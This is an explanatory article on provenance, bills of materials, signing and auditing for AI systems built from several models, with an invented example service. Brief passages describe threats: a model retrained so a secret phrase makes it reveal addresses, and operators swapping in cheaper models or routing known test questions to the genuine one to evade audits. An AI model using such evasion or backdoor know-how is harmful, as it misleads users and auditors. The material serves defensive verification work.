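# Provenance and Verification for Systems Built from Several AI Models

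## What is a multi-model system, and what is there to verify?

A multi-model system is an AI system whose output depends on more than one trained model. One example is a chat service that sends easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large model. Another is a single downloadable model whose weights are the average of two other models' weights. Developers have many models to combine. *From Parameters to Behaviors* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to fuse language models, reports that Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, had more than two million in June 2026.

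The provenance of a model or an output is the record of where it came from and what people did to it. For a system of several models, the record has to cover which models it contains, how they depend on one another, and which of them contributed to a given answer. Users usually can't see any of this, only the text they send and receive. Verification means checking the record against the models, the machines and the outputs.

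### Ways of combining models

Merging takes place in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that fix how a model behaves. Someone takes several models of the same shape and computes the weights of one new model from theirs. Cai, Gu and colleagues give a general recipe. It starts from reference weights θ₀, usually those of a base model that other developers have fine-tuned, which means trained further for some narrower purpose. Subtracting θ₀ from the weights of parent i leaves that parent's update Δᵢ, and the merged weights are

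θ = θ₀ + Σᵢ αᵢ Aᵢ(Δᵢ)

where αᵢ sets how strongly parent i counts and Aᵢ is an optional transformation of the update, for instance one that drops some of its entries. With two parents, αᵢ = ½ and no transformation, the formula reduces to a plain average.

Plain averaging of two models' weights generally works only when the models share an ancestor. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives a bound that helps explain why. The loss (the error that training reduces) of the averaged model exceeds the mean loss of its two parents by at most (K/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where K limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. Two fine-tunes of one base model lie close together, so the bound is small. Models from separate training runs lie far apart, partly because reordering the hidden units within a layer leaves the network's function unchanged. A network with m hidden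 layers of n units therefore has (n!)^m equivalent sets of weights, and nothing makes two runs settle on the same ordering, so averaging them mixes unrelated units. Methods for realigning the units exist, but a working merge is still a fair hint that its parents share an ancestor.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains to sit beside a frozen base model. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in the preprint *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that the serving software must load an adapter with the exact base model on which it was trained, and that any other version gives undefined behaviour. No package manager enforces this kind of dependency, in which one component works correctly only with a particular version of another. Cesarano and Monperrus call it a behavioural coupling.

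Developers can also combine models through training data. In distillation, a developer collects a teacher model's answers, or the probabilities it assigns to each next word, and trains a student model to imitate them. The student need not contain any of the teacher's weights or share its architecture, but it can still pick up the teacher's errors and stylistic habits. Cai, Gu and colleagues name DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2 among recent models whose developers used a form of distillation.

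After a merge or a distillation, the new model runs without its parent models, so they can only be identified from traces they left in it. The other kinds of combination keep every member model in use, so at least someone with access to the machine can observe the system as it answers.

In *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) sort many of these by when the models are combined. Before any model answers, a router estimates how well each candidate would handle the question, often factoring in price, and sends the question to one of them. During generation, software can average several models' probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), which takes extra work when the models split text into different tokens. Once complete answers exist, an ensemble can put them to a vote. A cascade sends the question to a cheap model first, and to a stronger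 one only if the first answer looks unreliable. Chen (2026) notes in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that none of these three methods can be right on a question that every member gets wrong, because routers, votes and cascades all return an answer that one of the members gave.

Models can also work in a pipeline, where each has its own job and one stage's output becomes the next stage's input. A common first stage is retrieval: an embedding model turns the question into a list of numbers, a search index finds the stored passages with the most similar numbers, and the system adds those passages to the answer model's prompt. This creates another behavioural coupling, because an index is valid only for the embedding model that produced its entries. Later, a judge model may compare candidate answers, or a filter may block or rewrite them. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that a service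 with such filters can behave quite differently from the same model tested on its own.

### An example service

The running example is an invented service that answers questions using a company's documents. The embedding model and the index fetch passages, and the router sends the question to one of three answer models. If the question is hard, the router sends it to more than one, and the judge then chooses among their answers.

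| Part | Origin or job | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Router | Chooses among A, B and C | The strengths of A, B and C when the operator tuned the router |
| Model A | Merge of X1 and X2, two fine-tunes of base model X | X1, X2 and, through them, X |
| Model B | Another fine-tune of X | X |
| Model C | Separate training run | Nothing that A or B depends on |
| Judge | Picks one answer when there are several | The form in which A, B and C write their answers |
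| Embedding model | Turns questions and passages into numbers | Its own training run |
| Search index | Holds the documents in numerical form | The embedding model that produced the entries |

Six trained models run in this service, and three more, X, X1 and X2, affect its behavior without running in it. An inventory of the parts, known in the industry as an AI bill of materials, would have to include those three to be of much use when somebody finds a flaw in X.

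### Four claims

Suppose the operator attaches a note to an answer: "Model B, a fine-tune of X, wrote this. Our service never gives out home addresses." The note contains four claims, any one of which can be true while the other three are false. The identity claim is that the file running as B is the one B's supplier released. The ancestry claim is that this file descends from X. The execution claim is that this file produced this answer. The property claim is that the service as a whole never gives out home addresses.

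An identity check can pass while other claims about the system are false. The operator may have loaded exactly the file that the supplier released, even though the supplier built it on another base model and falsely named X to benefit from its reputation. The router may also have sent this question to C, which copied an address from a retrieved document. Checking the file more carefully would not reveal any of this. Cesarano and Monperrus stress that a match between files gives no information about the process that produced them. With ordinary software, an outsider can often check that process by recompiling the source code and comparing the results. Training cannot be checked this way, because two runs of the same procedure on the same machine give different weights.

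Suppose someone trains the genuine B a little further so that a secret phrase makes it reveal addresses, then puts the altered file in B's place. The new file still descends from X, so a test for traces of X would correctly pass it. But it is no longer the released file, the service is no longer safe, and the answer being checked may have come from C anyway. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) distinguishes fingerprinting, which aims to authenticate a model's origin, from auditing an API (the interface through which programs query a model), which checks whether the provider serves the model it advertises.

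Suppose the operator has stored a model of unknown origin under the name B, and this model leaks addresses. A perfect proof of execution would succeed, because it would correctly show the user that the file stored as B computed the answer, even though it was the wrong file.

Auditors often test something weaker than the execution claim. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) states the hypothesis that a provider is honest as P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x) for all prompts x that the auditor might send, meaning that the service gives each answer y with the same probability as the advertised model would. This describes behaviour over many questions, so testing it cannot establish which model produced a particular answer. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes a protocol that records each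 stage's output and lets anyone re-run the stage to see whether a similar output comes back. With a fixed similarity threshold and five re-runs per check, outputs fabricated for the same question passed in 27 of 29 trials on a small synthetic pipeline. An untampered record of a plausible output therefore does not prove that the stage produced it.

The property claim can also be true when the other three are false. For example, a filter at the end of the pipeline may remove every address even though the operator has swapped B for an unrelated model and C wrote the answer. The other three claims still matter to people who care only about the property, because the evidence for a property usually comes from tests of one particular assembly. If B changes after the tests, the results apply to a system that no longer exists.

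### Cryptographic and hardware tools

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short digest of fixed length. According to the glossary entry *hash function* from NIST, the US standards institute, an approved function must make it infeasible to find an input that gives a chosen digest, or two different inputs that give the same one. If B's supplier publishes the digest of the file, anyone with a copy can recompute it and detect a change of even a single bit. This tests whether the copy is identical to the file the supplier hashed, not whether the two behave alike. An operator who stores the weights at lower precision to save memory, a step called quantization, gets a new digest even though the model behaves almost as before.

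A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes the usual security goal as preventing an attacker who has seen many signed messages from signing a new one. An attestation is a signed statement that some artifact, process or machine state existed. The signature establishes who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is true.

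A commitment lets the owner of some data fix it now and reveal it later. It should be hiding, so that it gives away nothing about the data, and binding, so that the owner cannot later reveal different data. The operator of the example service could publish commitments to the weights of all six models in January and reveal the weights to an auditor in June. A bare digest binds well but hides less well, because anyone who can guess the data can confirm the guess, so practical schemes often mix in a random number.

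A trusted execution environment is hardware that isolates a computation from the rest of the machine and encrypts the memory it uses. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, explains how a remote user checks it. The hardware issues a report containing details of the processor and measurements of the running workload, such as a hash of the code. It signs the report with a key that the processor's maker has certified. The user verifies the signature and compares the measurements with the expected ones. ANSSI warns that some of the software inside the environment may not be measured. The measurements also need to cover the model weights, because a report that covers only the serving program does not identify B.

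A zero-knowledge proof shows a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Combined with a commitment, it lets an operator prove that the committed model computed a given output from a given input while the weights stay secret. Balan and colleagues note that such proofs can also cover a model's score on a benchmark, which is one way to verify a property of the model. Producing the proofs takes extra computation. *Sable* (2026), a preprint about a newer proof system, reports that the earlier zkLLM takes 30.2 picoseconds per parameter and token for a model of 13 billion parameters, or about 0.4 seconds of proving for every token. The more recent FlashProve needs 0.56 picoseconds per active parameter and token, on a faster chip. Sable's own proofs take a similarly short time on one of its test models. They show that the computation was correct but do not hide the weights, so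 they are not zero-knowledge.

### Who might deceive whom

Which of these tools helps depends on whom the verifier distrusts. A supplier might deceive the operator by misstating a model's lineage or shipping something harmful. Cesarano and Monperrus recall that in February 2024 researchers found about 100 models on Hugging Face that ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them. A supplier's signature doesn't protect the operator in either case, because a dishonest supplier can sign a mislabeled or malicious file.

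The operator might deceive the user to save money, since large models are expensive to run. Cai, Shi and colleagues describe an operator who serves an 8-billion-parameter model under the name of a 70-billion-parameter one, or a quantized version under the name of the original. To avoid detection, the operator could swap models for only some questions, or recognise well-known test questions and send those to the genuine model. Such swaps are harder to detect in a multi-model service because its router already sends different questions to different models, and honest routing can look much the same from outside as dishonest routing.

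An outsider might alter a component without the supplier or operator knowing. Signatures work best against this threat, but they can miss changes made through a compromised build system. Early in 2026, attackers got into the build system of LiteLLM, a software library that gives programs one interface to many model providers, and published a release that stole passwords and keys from its users' machines. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, such a release can carry valid signatures because the legitimate build system produced it. On a rented machine, ANSSI groups the possible attackers into another customer on the same hardware, an administrator, someone with physical access, and the chip's manufacturer or someone in its supply chain. It considers trusted execution environments a useful extra layer but not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks.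 This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the hardware to check an operator's claims, since the operator is often the administrator.

Discrepancies can also arise without any deception. Cai, Shi and colleagues mention operators who reroute questions to another variant because the requested one is overloaded. An engineer may update the embedding model but forget to rebuild the index, so the service retrieves worse passages yet still returns plausible answers, with no error message. The company behind an outside model may change it without notice, leaving the operator with prompts and filters that nobody has tested with the new version. In Alimoğlu's own experiment, two re-runs of one question came out 0.95 apart on a scale where he later set the limit for a match at about 0.61, because a command-line tool had picked up the settings of the machine it ran on without warning.

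## What should the record of a multi-model system contain?

The AI bill of materials grew out of the software bill of materials, or SBOM, which lists the packages inside a software product. In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published a list of minimum contents for an AI system's SBOM. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) presents the list as practical guidance that will probably change as the technology does. The list supplements the minimum elements for ordinary software, most recently updated in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners.

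### The G7 list

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group sorted 50 elements into seven clusters:

| Cluster | Elements | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The record itself: its author, date, format and signature |
| System level properties | 9 | The system as a whole, its components and the data flow between them |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, version, producer, digest, lineage, training and licence |
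| Datasets properties | 10 | Each dataset's origin, content, sensitivity and licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware on which the system runs |
| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certifications and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security metrics and operating figures such as uptime |

Only a few of these elements describe how models fit together. "System components" lists the models, databases and other software in the system, which for the example service are the six running models and the search index. "System data flow" covers what passes between components, including calls to outside services. Here the operator could explain that the router sends questions to A, B or C and that the judge reads their answers. The working group accepts a link, a reference or a description in this field, so the operator may record the router's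 rules in a paragraph of prose or on a web page that someone later edits.

"Dependency relationship" records that one piece of software includes another or largely derives from it. The working group had copied and modified software in mind, and it put the element in the metadata cluster rather than with the models. "Model hash value" holds the digest of the weights or the model file. An author who has no access to the file should mark the value as unknown. An operator who uses a model only through an API therefore can't fill in the one element that would identify it exactly.

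Lineage has no separate element and belongs in "Model description", with the model's capabilities and known weaknesses. The working group's examples mention a predecessor used for fine-tuning or distillation, but don't mention merging. An author can name two parents, but has no standard way to show whether model A is a merge of X1 and X2 or a fine-tune of X1 on X2's answers. The list also has no element for saying that one component works only with a particular version of another.

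The working group considered adding an element for how autonomously a system makes decisions but left it out for now. It also warns that an SBOM for AI does not improve security by itself, and that operators need to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

### Formats for writing it down

The working group leaves the choice of file format to the author. Two common formats are CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Both began with ordinary software. Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili (2026), in *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials*, date CycloneDX's fields for models and datasets to 2023 and SPDX's to 2024. A third option is PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013 for describing the origin of any object, from a newspaper chart to a laboratory sample. The three express the basic relations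 differently:

| Relation | CycloneDX | SPDX 3 | W3C PROV |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service contains B | B appears under `components` | service `contains` B | service `hadMember` B |
| B derives from X | X appears among B's `ancestors` | B `descendantOf` X | B `wasDerivedFrom` X |
| The index is used by the service | service `dependsOn` index | service `dependsOn` index | an answering run `used` the index |

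In PROV, "used" connects an activity to a thing, so the author has to describe the event in which the thing was used. This takes more work, but it lets the author attach a date, a responsible person or a setting to the event. SPDX offers something similar for software builds. Its *RelationshipType* defines relations for a build's inputs and outputs, along with more than 50 others. One of them, `trainedOn`, links a model to its training data, but none is specific to merging or distillation.

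CycloneDX records ancestry on the component itself. According to CycloneDX's *Pedigree*, the `ancestors` field lists the components that the current one derives from, and related fields list its descendants and variants. Neither `ancestors` nor SPDX's `descendantOf` shows how one model was derived from another. If someone discovers a backdoor in model X, the operator will have to look elsewhere in the record to find out whether a model derived from X contains X's weights or only learned from its answers.

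A missing entry can mean that the developer checked and found no dependency, or that they never looked. HexDocs' *SBoM.CycloneDX.V17.Dependency*, the documentation of a software library for CycloneDX, recommends reading a component's absence from the dependency graph as "unknown". A component with no dependencies needs an explicit empty entry. The record's author can also label a whole list of dependencies as complete or unknown, as in an example from CycloneDX. C's entry in the example service should be this explicit, because the claim that C shares no ancestor with A or B is unreliable if nobody checked.

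### A record for the example service

Suppose that whoever made model A combined 60% of X1 with 40% of X2. A short record of the service could then look like this, with invented version numbers and only the first characters of each digest:

| Part | Version and digest | Derived from | Has to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router | 3.0, 41c0… | Its own training run | A, B and C in the versions below |
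| Model A | 1.0, 9be2… | X1 (60%) and X2 (40%) | |
| Model B | 2.1, 07fa… | X | |
| Model C | 5.0, d318… | Its own training run | |
| Judge | 1.2, 6e90… | Its own training run | The answer format of A, B and C |
| Embedding model | 1.0, 5a6b… | Its own training run | |
| Search index | 1 June, c77d… | Company documents and embedding model 1.0 | Embedding model 1.0 |
| X1 (not running) | 1.0, e4f7… | X | |
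| X2 (not running) | 1.0, 83ac… | X | |
| X (not running) | 4.0, 2b8d… | Its own training run | |

Both industry formats have standard fields for the names, versions, digests and parents. The 60% and 40% have none in CycloneDX. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* provides a general store of names and values for data that the standard doesn't cover, and A's entry could use it like this:

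```
"type": "machine-learning-model",
"name": "Model A",
"version": "1.0",
"pedigree": {
  "ancestors": [
    { "type": "machine-learning-model", "name": "X1",
      "properties": [{ "name": "merge-share", "value": "0.6" }] },
    { "type": "machine-learning-model", "name": "X2",
      "properties": [{ "name": "merge-share", "value": "0.4" }] }
  ],
  "notes": "Weighted average, no entries dropped"
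}
```

The name "merge-share" is made up. CycloneDX encourages but does not require developers to register names of general interest, so another developer might write "alpha" or "weight", and a program that compares records would treat the three as different properties. The merging method goes in the notes as free text.

SPDX has a better place for the recipe if the author treats the merge as a build, with X1 and X2 as the inputs and A as the output. The build description can hold a digest of the configuration file, where merging software usually keeps the proportions. It can also hold parameters, though the author still has to choose their names.

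A full merge recipe sometimes needs a third model. In the general formula for merging, each parent's update is its difference from reference weights θ₀, here those of X. With shares of 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to one, X cancels out and A is 0.6 X1 + 0.4 X2. The shares need not add up to one, so people also use shares such as 0.8 and 0.8, which give 0.8 X1 + 0.8 X2 − 0.6 X. Reproducing that model requires X's weights too, so the record should name X as an input to the merge as well as an ancestor of both parents.

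Merging is arithmetic on existing files, so an auditor who has the recorded parents, shares, numerical precision and software version can repeat it and compare digests. If the method drops entries at random, the auditor also needs the random seed. Training can't be checked this way, so Cesarano and Monperrus recommend separating it from the deterministic steps in a model's production, which outsiders can check by digest. They don't list merging as a deterministic step, but it would be one if its recipe were exact.

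Licences cause a different problem, because the first conformance rule in SPDX's AI profile requires exactly one concluded licence for every AI package. If X1 and X2 have different licences, whoever writes A's record has to decide which terms govern the merge.

The served file may also differ from the one in the supplier's record. A quantized copy of B has its own digest, but people commonly keep using the old name, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out. The record should list both files and link them. It should also include run-time settings. Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, extended CycloneDX with custom fields for the model's digest, quantization, batch size and processor type. They tested the scheme in a simulated secure research environment with a model that uses decision trees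 to predict cancer outcomes, so its usefulness for services built from language models is still unknown.

Cesarano and Monperrus would add release decisions to the record. Suppose the operator accepts a new version of B only if it scores above 80 on an internal test. Lowering the threshold to 75 can change which model goes into service, even if neither candidate's training changes.

The entries can still be false, even if someone signs them. A supplier can name a false parent model, though tests on the model itself may reveal this. Only a log kept at run time can show which of the listed models wrote a particular answer.

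### Components that have to match

The last column of the table lists the behavioural couplings, which account for most of the ways a service can break without any single component being at fault. Besides adapters that need one exact base model and indexes that need one exact embedding model, Cesarano and Monperrus describe a coupling between prompts and output formats. For example, the judge's prompt might tell it to compare whatever follows the word "Answer:". If a new version of B writes "Final response:" instead, the judge may treat B's answers as empty and stop choosing them. The judge's version number hasn't changed, so its inventory entry looks the same as before.

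The index is harder to get right because the failure looks like normal operation. For example, suppose an embedding model produces only two numbers per text. Version 1.0 gives a passage about parental leave the numbers (1, 0) and a passage about travel expenses (0, 1), and the index stores both. An employee asks about parental leave, and version 1.0 turns the question into (0.9, 0.1). The search software multiplies the matching numbers and adds the products, which gives the leave passage a score of 0.9 and the travel passage 0.1, so it returns the leave passage.

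The operator then installs version 2.0 but does not rebuild the index. The new model has learned the same distinction with the two positions swapped, so it turns the same question into (0.1, 0.9). The leave passage now scores 0.1 and the travel passage 0.9, because the index still holds the old entries. The search software returns the travel passage with a score as high as the correct passage used to get, and the answer model uses this passage from the expenses policy to write a fluent reply about parental leave.

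Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and two versions rarely differ by a clean swap, but the search software can still compare mismatched vectors without an error if they have the same length. If version 2.0 produced longer vectors than version 1.0, the software would probably stop with an error, which would alert the operator. When the lengths match, the dashboards for speed and errors stay normal, as Cesarano and Monperrus note, and the first sign of trouble may be complaints from users.

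Even a careful inventory would not reveal this error if it listed only the parts. The new embedding model's digest matches the one its supplier published, and the index file is exactly the one the operator built in June. The error is in pairing them. To catch it, the record has to state which embedding model the index needs, and a program has to compare that with the model that is running. CycloneDX's dependency entries refer to components by identifier, so the operator can record that the index depends on embedding model 1.0, but the file format does not stop anyone from starting the service with version 2.0.

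### A lockfile for the whole assembly

Ordinary software handles this with a lockfile, which lists the exact version of every package a program uses, often with digests. The package manager installs exactly those versions, so a developer can use last month's lockfile to get last month's program. Cesarano and Monperrus propose an equivalent for AI systems. It would pin each model, adapter, prompt, filter and index to a digest or a dated snapshot, and declare which pairs have to match. A program called a resolver would check these declarations before the system starts. In the example, it would find that index c77d… needs embedding model 5a6b… but that the current model has a different digest. It would then keep the system from starting until someone rebuilt the index or restored the old model.

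This works well for adapters and indexes, which require an exact match, but prompts are harder. A new version of B might keep the old answer format and work perfectly with the judge, in which case a strict lockfile would block a harmless update. It might also keep the format but become too cautious, which the judge's prompt wasn't written to handle. Ordinary software developers use version numbers to signal whether an update is compatible, but model weights carry no such signal, and a digest doesn't show compatibility either. The resolver would need to run tests for these couplings, and the operator would need to decide which ones. The proposal is a research direction in a preprint, without an implementation or experiment.

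It also depends on the operator's control over the files. If the operator replaces C with a model that another company runs behind an API, the record can still describe the connection, because CycloneDX has entries for outside services, their addresses and the direction of data flow. The lockfile can also name a version. But enforcing that version would require a local copy of the weights or a neutral registry whose history nobody can rewrite, and Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a commercial provider usually offers neither. The provider can put different weights behind the same name, and the operator's software has no digest to check.

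In a well-known comparison, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% within three months. An operator can't undo such a change by restoring old prompts and filters once the old model is unavailable. Where a provider offers dated versions, the operator can pin one, but has to trust that the label always refers to the same weights. The operator also loses access when the provider retires that version. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest contracts in which the provider promises stable versions and publishes a cryptographic commitment to what it serves. These measures alone would not show which model answered a given question.

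### What existing records contain

Few published models come with enough information to fill in even a simple record. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads in a snapshot of 2,942,466 public models on Hugging Face. An OWASP tool collected what it could find on each model's page, wrote a CycloneDX record, and scored the record out of 100 by checking which fields were present. The average score was 54.31 and the highest was 68.70.

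| Information | Share of the 97,940 records |
|---|---|
| Name, version and package address | 100% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Link to the source code repository | 58.70% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Training settings (hyperparameters) | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.50% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.76% |
| A description with real content | 0.22% |

The scores are too high for some records and probably too low for others. Nearly every record has a description, but only 211 have one that goes beyond placeholder text. The tool found no statement of intended use in any of the 97,940 records, which is hard to believe and suggests that it misses information written in an unexpected form. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction method may affect which fields appear. The sample also leaves out private models and nearly all little-used ones.

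The score's main weakness for multi-model systems is that it has no field for parent models or for the digest of the weights. A merged model's page could omit both parents without losing points. Erfan and colleagues collected Hugging Face's own information about base models, but their field-by-field results don't report how often it was present. So the study shows that documentation is generally thin, but not how much of popular models' ancestry is recorded.

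Cesarano and Monperrus describe a case in which records of ancestry were missing. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The Observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible. Nobody could list those models, because no software linked the dataset to the models derived from it.

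Tracing in that direction needs what Cesarano and Monperrus call traceability, the ability to list and verify all of an artifact's ancestors and descendants. They argue that today's AI bills of materials describe single artifacts and don't connect them into a graph. CycloneDX and SPDX both accept several parents, so the file formats are less of an obstacle than this suggests. But a reader can't trace any further from the entry for X1 in A's record unless X1's developer also publishes a record and both records use the same identifier. Developers have reasons not to publish, including trade secrets, data licences that forbid disclosure, and the fear of being sued over what the record reveals. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore want a way to make signed statements about a model's ancestry that disclose no more than the reader needs. They expect that getting many developers to use it would take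 contracts or regulation.

### Legal duties

The G7 list is voluntary. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's briefing, contrasts it with the EU AI Act, whose parallel obligations are binding once they take effect. The briefing suggests that using the list could help companies meet at least some of those obligations.

One of those obligations, in Article 53 of the Act, requires the provider of a general-purpose model released since August 2025 to give documentation to firms that intend to integrate the model into their own systems. The documentation must explain the model's capabilities and limitations and include items listed in an annex, such as the architecture, the number of parameters and the format of inputs and outputs. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they belong to the Act's most capable class, models with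 systemic risk. If X is an open model without systemic risk, its developer does not have to give this documentation to the operator of the example service.

The Act will require more for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, when those rules take effect. The provider of a high-risk system will have to document how it used, integrated or modified models from other companies. It will also need written agreements with many of its suppliers about the information and technical access they give it.

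A company that modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of the modified model and take on duties for the changes it made. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the compute (the number of arithmetic operations) used to train the original model. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk.

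Merging takes far too little compute to reach the threshold, even though the merged model can behave differently from both of its parents. Suppose X has 70 billion parameters and its training took 6 × 10²⁴ operations, so that the threshold is 2 × 10²⁴. Computing 0.6 X1 + 0.4 X2 takes two multiplications and one addition per parameter, or about 2 × 10¹¹ operations. The threshold is roughly ten trillion times higher, and even the fallback figure for ordinary models is more than a hundred billion times higher.

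The result changes if the compute used to train the parent models counts. One could treat A as a modification of X1 that adds all of X2, including the compute X2 inherited from X. The added compute would then be about equal to the compute that went into X1, well over the threshold of a third, and whoever made A would become a provider. The threshold compares one modification with one original, but a merge has at least two originals, so the result depends on which compute one chooses to count, which has nothing to do with how A behaves. If only the arithmetic of the merge counts, whoever made A stays below the threshold and has no duty under Article 53 to tell the operator which models went into it or in what proportions.

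## How are components and build steps tied to signed claims?

Radanliev and colleagues warn that an attacker could rewrite an unsigned bill of materials or add a malicious dependency without anyone noticing. A signature ties the list to someone who vouches for it. Developers can sign a claim about files ("these are the files we released") or about a build step ("this program made that file from these inputs").

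### Signing a model made of many files

A released language model is usually a folder containing the weights, often split across several large files, along with a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that if a publisher signs each file separately, users could mix signed files that were never meant to go together. For example, someone could combine the tokenizer from version 1 of a model with the weights from version 2, and every signature would still pass.

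Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format from the Open Source Security Foundation that puts one signature on the whole folder. It works like this:

1. The signing program hashes every file.
2. It writes a manifest, which pairs each file's path with its digest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the result as a separate file, so the model's own files don't change.
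4. Before loading the model, the user's software checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the new digests with the signed ones.

Red Hat tried this on a small IBM model. Verification succeeded on the complete folder and failed after the tester deleted the configuration file, even though the weights were intact. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) explains that developers often sign only some files, such as the weights, instead of the whole folder, leaving attackers free to alter the prompt templates and settings.

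The user also has to know whose signature to expect. Developers can sign with an ordinary key or a certificate, or they can use Sigstore, an open-source project, so they don't have to look after a long-lived key. With Sigstore, the developer logs in with an account from a provider such as Google or GitHub and receives a short-lived certificate, and Sigstore records each signing in a public log that only allows additions. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the user has to name the expected identity when verifying. If an attacker alters model B and signs it with another account, the check will fail because the identity is wrong. Developers can also watch the log for signatures in their name that they didn't make.

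*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that the log records who signed a file but not which site distributed it. Someone could therefore upload an old version of B that has a known flaw and give it the new version's name, and the developer's signature would still be valid. To catch this, the operator has to compare the file's digest with the one in the service's record.

### Who signs, and who checks

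NVIDIA signs every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog, according to its *Model Signature Verification*. IBM signs all the Granite 4.0 models it publishes on Hugging Face, though its *Signature verification* describes the feature as experimental. HiddenLayer, a security firm that helped write the specification, reports that Google's model hub Kaggle is adopting it too. When Jiang and colleagues studied Hugging Face in 2023, developers there rarely signed information about a model's origin, according to Cesarano and Monperrus's summary of the study.

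IBM also signs the adapters in its *granitelib core r1.0*, and each signature covers the three files in that adapter's folder. The base model isn't in that folder, so the signature can pass even if an operator loads the adapter onto the wrong base. Similarly, the index's signature can pass even if the example service uses the wrong embedding model, so the operator would also need to sign the lockfile that pairs them.

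Few operators check signatures automatically. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) describes signature enforcement as still manual at the point where servers download models. Under NVIDIA's instructions, for example, the user finds out which version of the model a software package contains, downloads the model, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate separately, and then runs the verification command. NVIDIA's serving software compares checksums automatically, but this is separate from verifying the signature. For Kubernetes, a common system for running software on many machines, Sigstore offers a tool that verifies a model before it loads, but only for workloads that an operator has labelled for checking.

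### Signed accounts of a build step

Developers can use in-toto, a framework for signed statements about the steps in a software supply chain, to record how they made a model's files. A model signature doesn't include this information. Each in-toto statement identifies one or more files by digest and makes a claim about them. When the step is a build, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines what the claim should contain. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists these contents as the builder's identity, the instructions, the parameters, the environment variables and the digests of the dependencies.

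A statement about the merge that produced model A could contain the following:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | Model A, 9be2… |
| Builder | The build server of A's supplier |
| Inputs | X1, e4f7… and X2, 83ac… |
| Instructions | Weighted average, version 1.3 of the merging program |
| Parameters | Shares of 0.6 and 0.4, 16-bit precision |

If the operator then quantizes A, a second statement lists 9be2… as its input. An auditor can follow the digests from the deployed file back to X1 and X2. If someone swapped the file between the two steps, the input digest in the second statement would not match the output digest in the first.

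Cesarano and Monperrus object that SLSA and in-toto can only represent deterministic steps with a single parent. The single-parent claim seems too strong, because a SLSA statement can list several dependencies, so a merge is no harder to record than a program built from two libraries. As with bills of materials, it is harder to record whether a dependency was a parent model or a teacher.

### The LiteLLM takeover

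A signed build statement is only as reliable as the system that issues it. In the LiteLLM attack, a group called TeamPCP published a malicious release through the library's legitimate build system. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, the attackers gained access through a compromised dependency of that system.

If the router in the example service reached its answer models through LiteLLM, the signatures on all six models would still have passed verification, because the attackers had not touched the models. A lockfile pinned to the previous release would have kept the new release out until somebody updated the lockfile. If the build was reproducible, an outsider could also have rebuilt the library from its public source code and found that its digest differed from that of the published package.

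Cesarano and Monperrus point out that the same build system may also export models and deploy settings. An attacker who controls it could also sign an altered model, which outsiders would find much harder to detect.

### Why a trained model is different

Two runs of the same training procedure give different weights partly because graphics processors (GPUs) add long lists of numbers in an order that can vary, and computers round after each addition. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Differences of this size build up over millions of training steps into visibly different weights.

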